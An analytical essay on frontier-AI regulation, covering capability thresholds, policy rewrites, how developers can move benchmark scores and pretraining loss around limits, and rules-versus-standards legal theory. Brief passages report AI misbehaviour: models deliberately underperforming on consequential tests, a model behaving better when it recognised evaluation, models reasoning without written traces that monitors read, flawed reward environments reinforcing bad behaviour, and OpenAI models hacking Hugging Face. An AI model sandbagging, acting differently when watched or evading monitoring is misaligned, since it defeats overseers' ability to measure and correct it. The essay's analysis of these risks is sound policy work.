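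The reason is credible, since a competitor would benefit greatly from a method that makes training more efficient. But outsiders need the same evidence to judge whether AI caused the acceleration and whether it will continue, which are the parts of Anthropic's definition that depend most on judgement. The company had the same difficulty earlier in 2026, when it attributed a jump in capability to human researchers. It acknowledged that its interviews with the people involved were its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

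### Replaced tests

Anthropic first ran out of useful tests for this ability in early 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that the model scored so high on most of its automated tests of AI research that they could no longer rule anything out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools.

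METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which also relied on a staff survey. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, such as METR's own tests. It found the survey too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no".

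Staff surveys are also unreliable because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises a later survey and asks Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. That is close to the tenfold figure from Cotra's model, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

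By August, even Anthropic's best remaining tests had saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk "low", but with less confidence. Other companies face the same problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure in public models.

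### Rewritten frameworks

Developers have also changed the thresholds, or the consequences of crossing them, as their models improved. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer required protecting a model's weights from employees who already had access to the systems that process them. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

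OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in April 2025. The year before, it had rated GPT-4o just inside the "medium" band for persuasion, and under the old framework a "high" rating would have prevented a release. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules instead. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

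The largest change came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to stop training if a model reached a threshold and the company could not make it safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge in favour of more flexible responses. The new policy separated what Anthropic planned to do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

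The 2025 policy also defined faster research differently, measuring it against the average pace of the world's best models between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that pace at a 35-fold increase in effective training compute a year, so two years of progress in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold increase. The current definition instead uses the company's own fastest sustained progress and adds the conditions about cause and continuation. In April 2026, Anthropic described the rewording as a clarification that readers had asked for and that did not significantly change the policy.

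Critics say companies promise strict limits while their models are far from reaching them, then loosen the limits as the models get close. People may have trusted Anthropic, or gone to work there, because of promises it later withdrew. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by an Anthropic insider who supports the new policy, replies that the company could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace.

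The developers are right that many of the tests had stopped working, and keeping a test that every new model passes would protect nobody. Saturation explains why Anthropic needed new evidence, but not why it removed the pause, which the company attributed to competition. Its critics therefore have a stronger case about the pause than about the tests. Withdrawing a pledge can have the same effect as gaming a threshold, though it is not gaming in the usual sense because the company changes its duty rather than the measured number.

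### When the developer is also the judge

A developer that writes a capability threshold, chooses the test and interprets the result can favour itself at each step without reporting a false number. It can define the capability narrowly, choose a test that measures only part of it, or treat an ambiguous score as below the threshold. The staff who make these decisions may be sincere, but they work for a company that loses time and money if a release is delayed, and they know roughly which results would delay it.

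Under the notch model, this pressure should depend on K, the loss a company takes by crossing the threshold. A threshold that triggers a pause gives a company a strong reason to find that its models are below it. Under version 3.4, crossing the research threshold mainly commits Anthropic to work it had already planned. For example, it had launched its ambitious security projects by April. The company could therefore acknowledge in November that it had met the threshold and lose much less than it would have under the old policy. A lower K encourages candour, but it also makes the threshold less of a restraint on the company. The sequence of events does not show that Anthropic softened the policy for this reason.

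The share sale complicated the incentives. 杨 points out that a company that tells investors its research is speeding up is both warning them of a risk and advertising an advantage. American securities law also makes a company liable for leaving a material risk out of its prospectus, which may be why Anthropic first disclosed its determination in the prospectus.

California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to justify any material change within 30 days. But Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses the law's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate document, so the law does not necessarily require Anthropic to justify changes to the policy.

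### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can correct some of this bias, depending on what they can see and publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it tested the model but relied partly on the company's answers to a list of questions, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). OpenAI had some details removed from the published evaluation, but Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

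Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under weaker terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. Under new terms that Anthropic announced in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, six METR staff have access similar to that of employees, and the company cannot veto their reports.

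METR's longer stay gave the public information it would not otherwise have had, including the 1.97 figure and the size of the redactions. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

The evaluators still depended on Anthropic in several ways. Before METR had reached a conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic also offered a job to a member of the METR team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so a developer that dislikes a review can make the next one harder without vetoing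 anything.

METR also had no say in whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Anthropic announced its determination five days after METR published its report, but had already written on 2 November that it might meet the threshold imminently, so it is hard to tell how much METR's assessment influenced the decision. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. Lawmakers could then demand the forecasts that Anthropic removed from the report, which METR has no power to publish itself.

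## How test scores and training loss can be moved around a limit

Lawmakers who distrust developers' judgement about their own models might prefer a rule based on a fixed score, such as one that requires stronger safeguards once a model gets 80 percent of a hacking test right. But a score depends partly on luck and partly on how the tester runs the test, so even an honest developer could end up on either side of the limit.

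### The error in a score

A test contains only a sample of the questions that its designers could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√[p(1 − p)/n].

For a model that scores 78 percent on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22/100) = 0.041, or about 4 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 86 percent, so the tester cannot tell whether the model is above or below a limit of 80. Making the 2-point gap equal to two standard errors would take about 1,700 questions, which is a lot to ask of the specialists who write tests of dangerous abilities.

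A developer can also exploit sampling error. If a model would score 82 percent in the long run, it has about a one-in-four chance of scoring below an 80 percent limit on any set of 100 questions. If the developer runs three sets and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 58 percent. A vendor that tries hiring models until one passes the four-fifths test benefits from luck in the same way, but this developer can use the same model each time.

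More questions do not help if some of them are wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020, scores rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 to 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93 percent without cheating, and a limit of 95 percent would never take effect. Near the maximum, a gain of a point or two could reflect a large improvement in ability or almost none.

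### Prompts, tools, attempts and spending

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines an evaluation as the whole process of measuring a model's performance, including the test conditions and the method of grading. If a rule specifies only a test and a score, the developer can choose the rest of that process.

A model that refuses to discuss hacking will fail a hacking test it could have passed. A tester who rephrases the questions, or uses a version of the model without refusal training, will get a higher score from the same underlying ability. Tools can also raise the score, since a model that can run its code and read the error messages can correct mistakes that would otherwise make it fail.

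The number of attempts can make an even bigger difference. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is

1 − 0.7^10 = 0.97.

The tester could therefore report either 30 or 97 percent. Extra attempts raise the score less if the model can never solve some of the tasks. A model that solves half the tasks 60 percent of the time and never solves the others also averages 30 percent on one attempt, but it cannot score above 50 percent however many attempts it gets. Many models also score higher when the tester pays for them to reason for longer.

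The right test conditions depend on the threat. A hacker can let a model try an attack thousands of times and will usually know at once when it works, so a test with one attempt understates the danger. An amateur trying to make a pathogen has no such quick check, so a score that counts the best of many answers could overstate how much the model would help.

Test conditions can easily differ between models, as they do in Anthropic's own charts. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But 机器之心 reports that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one. That difference could explain some of the 3-point gap, and a limit of 178 would fall between the two scores.

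### Evidence from Chatbot Arena

The best evidence that developers adapt to a test comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that attracts press coverage and customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers.

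Singh and colleagues found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with some random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Collecting fresh votes for the winner would remove that bias. In practice the versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is real. The researchers entered private versions of their own, ran simulations, and concluded that a company could systematically raise its rating by choosing the best of several versions.

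Some companies also had far more data to learn from. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of this data. Increasing Arena data from zero to 70 percent of the training data raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions similar to the Arena's, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. They interpret this as the models learning what Arena voters like rather than improving in general. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, so they had an interest in the result as well as access to some of the data.

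A company can enter one version of a model in a ranking and release another. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place in the Arena's ranking, but The Verge reported that Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the Arena's organisers tested it, according to TechCrunch. Meta had partly disclosed the difference by labelling its entry as experimental, but a reader who saw only the ranking would have thought the released version had come second.

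Benchmark tuning was still a concern in 2026, when METR suggested that Anthropic's rivals may do more of it than Anthropic does, though METR did not measure how much.

### Aiming for a low score

Every company on the Arena wanted a high score, whereas a developer subject to a safety limit wants a low one. Some of the same methods would work for both. The developer could test several versions and report the lowest result, or test one version and release another. It would not train on the test's questions, because that normally raises scores, but it could test the model with weak prompts, few tools and a single attempt.

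A low score is also easier to produce than a high one, because any model can give wrong answers but none can keep solving hard problems without some relevant ability. Carmakers had a similar incentive to report low numbers when regulators tightened fuel-consumption rules, and they understated consumption.

Developers have a commercial reason to avoid low scores on general tests, because customers compare models before they buy. They have much less commercial reason to avoid a low score on a test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon, since ordinary customers do not want that ability. The Arena study is good evidence that large developers use whatever freedom a testing procedure gives them, but it cannot show how often they would use it to make a model look less dangerous, because nobody on the Arena had a reason to do that.

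Models can add to the problem, since in some experiments they have themselves underperformed on tests when a high score had consequences.

### Lowering the ability

A developer can also lower a model's score by making the model less capable of harm. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). If the model is really worse at hacking, this is not gaming, even though a limit of 85 percent would also have given Moonshot a reason to do it.

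The size of the improvement is open to interpretation. The share of tasks that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored only 33 percent. The drop in its score could also be due to sampling error. If each figure came from a separate set of 100 tasks, the drop would be 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance at the 5 percent level.

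Moonshot later published the model's weights, so other people can train it further, including on the material that Moonshot left out. Testers could do the same with a copy and measure how much training restores the score. A model that had only been taught to refuse should regain the ability after a little training, while one that never had the knowledge should take longer, but a rule based on the score alone would treat the two identically.

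### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers compare their models' pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for each token in a body of text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

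loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is their average, 0.80. A perfect prediction would contribute zero. OpenAI calls the loss "log-perplexity" because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At a loss of 0.99, a model gives the correct token an average probability of 37 percent, compared with 47 percent at 0.76 (these are geometric means, because loss is an average of logarithms).

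Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to commit not to cross each one until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Because a lower loss means a better model, the limit would be a minimum loss, and a developer gaming it would try to make its loss look higher. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want labs to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

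Such a limit could take effect soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.732 and, at the recent pace, would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

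### The case for loss

Loss has several advantages over a benchmark score. It reflects a wide range of abilities in one number and saturates more slowly than an ordinary test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and a sharp fall may be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Each token the model predicts counts as a test question, so sampling error is very small when the body of text is large enough.

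Developers can often forecast a model's loss before they train it. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang 2026) reports that Marin, an open research project, published a prediction in 2026 of 2.252 for a model that would take 10^23 FLOP to train, and that the finished model's loss was lower. A regulator could therefore ask for an estimate in advance, as the European Commission does with compute. But a developer that aimed for a loss just above a limit could cross it by accident if the model beat its forecast. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a count of compute leaves out. That makes loss more useful now that many of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

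A loss limit that applied to several companies would need a shared test. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses different data and units. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, but we can't tell from these figures which model predicts text better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset.

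Even on shared data, developers would have to agree on how to count tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one model's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 220 longer ones, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.91. On OpenAI's scale, that gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in how tokens are counted between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also admits that it has little held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

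### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool and has published Anthropic's figures, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compares OpenAI's loss figures with the same models' results on Anthropic's capability index.

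| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.5. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, but not the most.

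The figures support him on this point, and Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own proposal. The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. 机器之心 reports that METR found no acceleration in OpenAI's capability scores to match the sudden fall in loss during 2026. A loss limit that corresponds to one level of capability this year could correspond to another next year.

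Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no sacrifice. They could change how they adjust the model at the end of pretraining, or train it partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. After reinforcement learning, the model might perform just as well as it would have without these changes. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so they would not notice. In the notch model, a firm would give up almost nothing by stopping at the threshold, so almost every developer whose model would otherwise cross the limit would have a reason to stop there. Goodhart's law would then apply quickly, even if no developer falsified a number.

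Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that could never produce the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it would assign a probability of zero to some correct tokens and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In a milder version, a model with a loss of 0.76 might assign a probability of one in ten billion to the correct token 1 percent of the time. Each of these tokens would add about 23 to the total loss. This would raise the average by 0.23, to roughly the loss of GPT-3.5.

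An auditor who looked at the individual predictions would spot this trick immediately. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that also have an honest purpose. For example, a developer might train a model to predict several tokens at once because it works better, and this might raise the model's loss on single tokens. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and further train a copy of the model to reveal abilities the developer has obscured. They expect people to notice flagrant gaming, but concede that it may sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming.

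### The argument about safety

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, heavy training strengthens the resulting bad behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report.

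Kaplan also published results from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what people intended).

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This is weak evidence for a general rule. It covers four models from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

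OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a model with stronger pretraining may be able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Developers monitor many models by reading the reasoning they write before answering. Kaplan acknowledges that OpenAI found models could do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss fell, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning better than earlier models when asked to. He replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. Neither company has shown that its preferred route is safer, so Kaplan's first two objections are stronger than his third.

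Larsen and colleagues raise another problem, which affects many proposals for slowing AI. If developers stop at a limit but keep finding better ways to train, they will build up unused improvements. A thief could steal these, or a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would still support the proposal, preferably with limits on research into pretraining algorithms, because a delay would be valuable even if some of the progress came later.

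### What Kaplan would measure as well

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track three other things: a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how involved humans remain. For general capability, he suggests a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. He argues this would be harder to game than loss because, to game it, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

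An index also reduces the sampling error of any single test. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes Epoch's use of item response theory, a statistical method that estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together. But Anthropic's version relies on hundreds of benchmarks, and outsiders cannot rerun most of them because they are internal. Its scores are also not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. An index of finished models comes too late to stop a training run, so Kaplan still wants to watch loss.

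His argument about commercial cost is strongest for models on sale. A developer could still test an unreleased model with too few attempts or too small a budget, and no customer could compare the result with the model's ordinary performance. The company's own researchers would notice if the model itself were weaker, but they would lose nothing from a weak test. Kaplan would address this by giving outside evaluators access similar to employees', so that they can run the tests on internal models. These evaluators would be especially important for testing whether a model can evade monitoring, because a developer loses no sales when its model does badly on that test.

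## Rules versus standards in legal theory, applied to frontier AI

A fixed limit on pretraining loss would be a rule, whereas Anthropic's test of whether a developer has a "strong argument" for its models' safety is a standard. Legal scholars have compared the two since the nineteenth century, mostly in fields such as contracts and tax. Their work gives lawmakers some guidance on which parts of an AI law should be numeric, although frontier AI differs from the fields they studied.

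### The cost of writing a law and the cost of applying it

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide once, when they write a rule, but everyone who wants to obey a standard has to estimate what it means. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write, and a standard takes more work each time someone applies it.

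Let W be the extra cost of writing the rule, S the saving each time someone applies the rule instead of the standard, and n the number of applications over the law's life. The rule is cheaper when

n > W / S.

Suppose a rule costs $2 million to write and a standard costs $200,000, so the rule costs $1.8 million more to write (W). Each application costs $5,000 in advice and enforcement under the rule and $50,000 under the standard, so the rule saves $45,000 per application (S). The two break even at 1,800,000 / 45,000 = 40 applications.

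| Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.05 million | $0.7 million |
| 40 | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| 200 | $3 million | $10.2 million |

Speed limits are numbers because millions of drivers apply them every day. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A company that would have to pay $50,000 for a legal opinion may guess instead.

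### A small industry and a number that goes stale

Frontier AI has few developers, and numeric thresholds for it go out of date quickly. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 23 more models pass 10^26 operations in 2027. If each model needs one application of the law, the rule in the example has to stay useful for about 21 months to break even. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, developers would by then need only a fifth as much compute for the same ability. The example's costs are invented, but they show how a rule could go out of date at about the time it breaks even.

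This calculation counts only the models above the threshold. Every other developer also has to find out whether the law covers it, and with a numeric threshold nearly all of them can do so in a few minutes. If 2,000 companies each save $1,000 a year in legal advice, the savings cover the cost of the rule in the first year. The theoretical model therefore gives much stronger support for using a number to decide who is covered than for using one to decide what safeguards the few covered companies must adopt. California's law broadly follows this division, using numeric thresholds for compute and revenue but having large developers write their own safety frameworks.

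Kaplow's break-even condition leaves out mistakes, which can matter far more than lawyers' fees when models are dangerous. Suppose a mistaken release causes $1 billion of damage, the figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk. If using a crude numeric threshold leads to one more such release in every 22,000 applications than an official's judgment would, the damage cancels the $45,000 saved per application. But officials make mistakes too, and the condition can't be used to tell whether they would make fewer.

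Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. Critics of rules often compare a simple rule with a complicated standard, but lawmakers could also write a complicated rule. For AI, such a rule might combine compute, several test scores and the company's security. It would catch more of the dangerous models than a compute threshold alone, but lawmakers would have to know in advance which measures matter, and by 2026 many of the tests had become too easy for new models.

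A standard that a court applies only after an accident is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe, since the developer may be unable to pay for the damage. Officials can instead apply a standard before release, as they do with new drugs. This protects the public earlier, but a developer may spend heavily on a model before learning what officials require.

### Over- and under-inclusion

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer uses the example of a restaurant that bans dogs so that they won't annoy its customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out quiet dogs, and under-inclusive because it lets in annoying people. Every rule has this problem to some degree, since it relies on a generalisation that is only usually true. A manager who made an exception whenever the ban failed to serve its purpose would be deciding by that purpose alone, and the ban would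 make no difference to the decision.

Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, makes a similar point about setting the age of majority at 21. Some people under 21 are mature and some over 21 are not, so the rule requires officials to treat some people arbitrarily. Lawmakers adopt it anyway if they think this arbitrariness does less harm than letting an official judge each person's maturity.

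A compute threshold is over-inclusive when it catches a large but mediocre model, though the EU's rebuttable presumption makes its threshold less of a rule in Schauer's sense. A threshold is under-inclusive when it misses a capable model that took little compute to train, and it misses more of these models every year as algorithms improve. Gaming adds to the errors because companies look for cases the rule misses.

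### Walking the line

Kennedy describes how a rule lets the "bad man", who cares only about avoiding punishment, "walk the line" by doing as much harm as the wording allows. A seller that isn't sure how much a judge will expect it to disclose may be more honest than it would be under a precise rule. Nvidia's H20 chip was 1.3 percent below the point at which sellers had to notify the government, which shows how close a company can stay to a published limit.

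One of the three familiar replies Kennedy gives in defence of rules is that a vague standard also deters conduct that nobody wants to stop. In the earlier notch example, a firm loses $10,000 times the square of its distance from its best size, and crossing the threshold costs it $4 million. If firms know only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120, each extra unit of size in that range adds a one-in-40 chance of paying $4 million, an expected cost of $100,000. A firm in this range shrinks until giving up another unit would cost it more than that, which happens 5 units below its best size.

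| Firm's best size | Size with a known threshold at 100 | Size with an unknown threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 90 |
| 105 | 100 | 100 |
| 115 | 100 | 110 |

Under a vague standard, firms no longer cluster just below 100. But the firm at 95, which a published rule would have left alone, shrinks, and the firm at 115 shrinks less than it would under the published rule. Vagueness therefore doesn't necessarily make the most worrying firms more careful.

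Kennedy also replies that frightening but vague threats tend to be "paper tigers", because nobody is sure the punishment will come. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's warning to chipmakers is a good example, since Nvidia then sold the H20 for about a year. A mild but certain penalty might have had more effect.

The remaining reply is that clear rules let potential victims know when they must protect themselves. Buyers inspect goods when the law clearly leaves them to look after their own interests. This argument is weak when applied to most of the harms that frontier-AI laws address. A company can test a model before buying access to it, but Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer when OpenAI's models hacked it, and a person who catches an engineered disease had no product to inspect beforehand.

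### Tax avoidance and creative compliance

Kaplow's reasoning suggests writing precise rules for common situations and leaving rare ones to standards. In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, explains why this works badly when people can choose their situation. A tax rule may give the right answer for all the common transactions and the wrong one for a rare transaction. Once advisers notice, they sell the rare transaction to their clients and it becomes common. If two companies each save $1 million this way, the state loses little, but if 500 do, it loses $500 million.

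The legislature then writes another rule to cover that transaction, and advisers look for gaps in the new rule. Tax law made of rules therefore tends to become very complicated, because it has to cover cases that would be too rare to bother with elsewhere. Weisbach argues that a general anti-abuse standard allows the other rules to stay simpler.

Nvidia's successive chips for China followed the same pattern. Developers rarely publish their synthetic data, but the EU's exemption for public synthetic data could also make this common if those slightly above 10^25 FLOP start publishing it to reduce their training compute totals. Far fewer companies can copy each other in AI than in tax, but each gains more from finding a gap in the rules.

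Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan call this behaviour "creative compliance". In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), they describe companies that use the letter of the law to defeat its purpose without breaking it. British company law in the 1980s defined a subsidiary mainly by majority ownership or control of its board. A company could set up a business that it controlled in practice but that fell just outside the definition, borrow through it, and leave the debt out of the group's accounts.

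They doubt that replacing rules with standards would solve the problem. Companies facing a vague standard ask for guidance, regulators supply it, and advisers treat the guidance as a new set of rules. Something similar has happened in Europe. The AI Act does not specify how much a company must modify someone else's model to become responsible for the result, so the European Commission supplied the one-third test in its guidelines. The test helps honest companies plan, but it also lets a company avoid the duties by stopping at 32 percent.

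### The case for rules

According to Kennedy, writers since the nineteenth century have agreed on two great virtues of rules: certainty for the public and limits on arbitrary decisions by officials. A developer that knows the threshold is 10^26 can decide what to train, raise money and hire staff without asking anyone's permission. Two developers with the same total get the same answer, even if one has friends in government. If an official treats them differently, a court or a journalist can see it.

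Rules are also easier to enforce, which matters most when regulators are short of staff. New York City's law on hiring software uses a standard to define which tools it covers, and the city's enforcement department missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found. Poor enforcement was partly to blame, but a department will get through fewer cases if it has to investigate how much weight recruiters gave to a score than if it can check a number.

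Developers can also game a standard. If the law requires "reasonable" safeguards, a developer has a motive to exaggerate what they would cost, and it knows far more about those costs than the regulator does. Such exaggeration is harder to detect than a chip 1.3 percent below a limit. The Commerce Department could read Nvidia's specifications and change its rules, however slowly, but there is no public record of the safeguards that a company persuaded an official not to require.

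Kennedy warns, however, that precise rules can favour experienced parties with good lawyers over those without them. This is less of a concern for the leading AI companies, which can all afford advice, than for a start-up near the threshold. Even so, a start-up can check its own compute more easily than it can predict an official's opinion. A more serious problem is that every jurisdiction chooses its own number. Kennedy observes that separate age limits for voting, drinking and driving create more borderline disputes than a single age of majority. A developer that trains and sells models in several places may have to count compute differently for Europe and California, and so loses some of the certainty that numbers are supposed to provide.

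These advantages are large enough to justify using numbers to decide who must notify a regulator or submit to tests. They are a weaker reason for using numbers to judge whether a model is safe, because a clear and evenly applied answer is of little use if it is wrong.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that lawmakers start with general principles for frontier AI and make them more specific over time. For example, the principle that AI systems should be safe and secure might lead to a rule requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities with a particular procedure. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how companies followed the principles, while governments urgently built the expertise to write good rules. Some requirements could be rules from the beginning.

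They base this advice on seven assumptions:

- regulators and companies understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly;
- many safety practices are new;
- developers are best placed to improve them;
- developers' interests differ from the public's;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
- developers can cope with uncertainty about the law.

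Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules may be better if these assumptions are wrong. Two of the assumptions are in tension, because a regulator that struggles to write a good rule for lack of expertise will also struggle to reject a bad safety argument from a company that knows much more about the model. Their proposal therefore depends on close oversight. Without it, a principle such as "be safe" would largely leave each company to judge itself.

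Their approach fits Kaplow's model well. As safety practices mature, good rules take less work to write. If technical change also slows, each rule lasts longer and covers more cases. But the plan assumes that regulators learn faster than the technology changes, and the companies' experience so far gives reason to doubt this. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, replacing specific tests with a general duty to make a strong argument, because its models had outgrown the tests. A regulator that had written the 2025 tests into law would by now have had to repeal or replace many of them.

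Lawmakers should make some rules precise sooner than others. They can settle early on basic protections for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents within a fixed number of days, because neither depends on how models work. They have good reason to leave the definition of a dangerous ability open for longer, since it depends on the technology.

### Regulating companies instead of models

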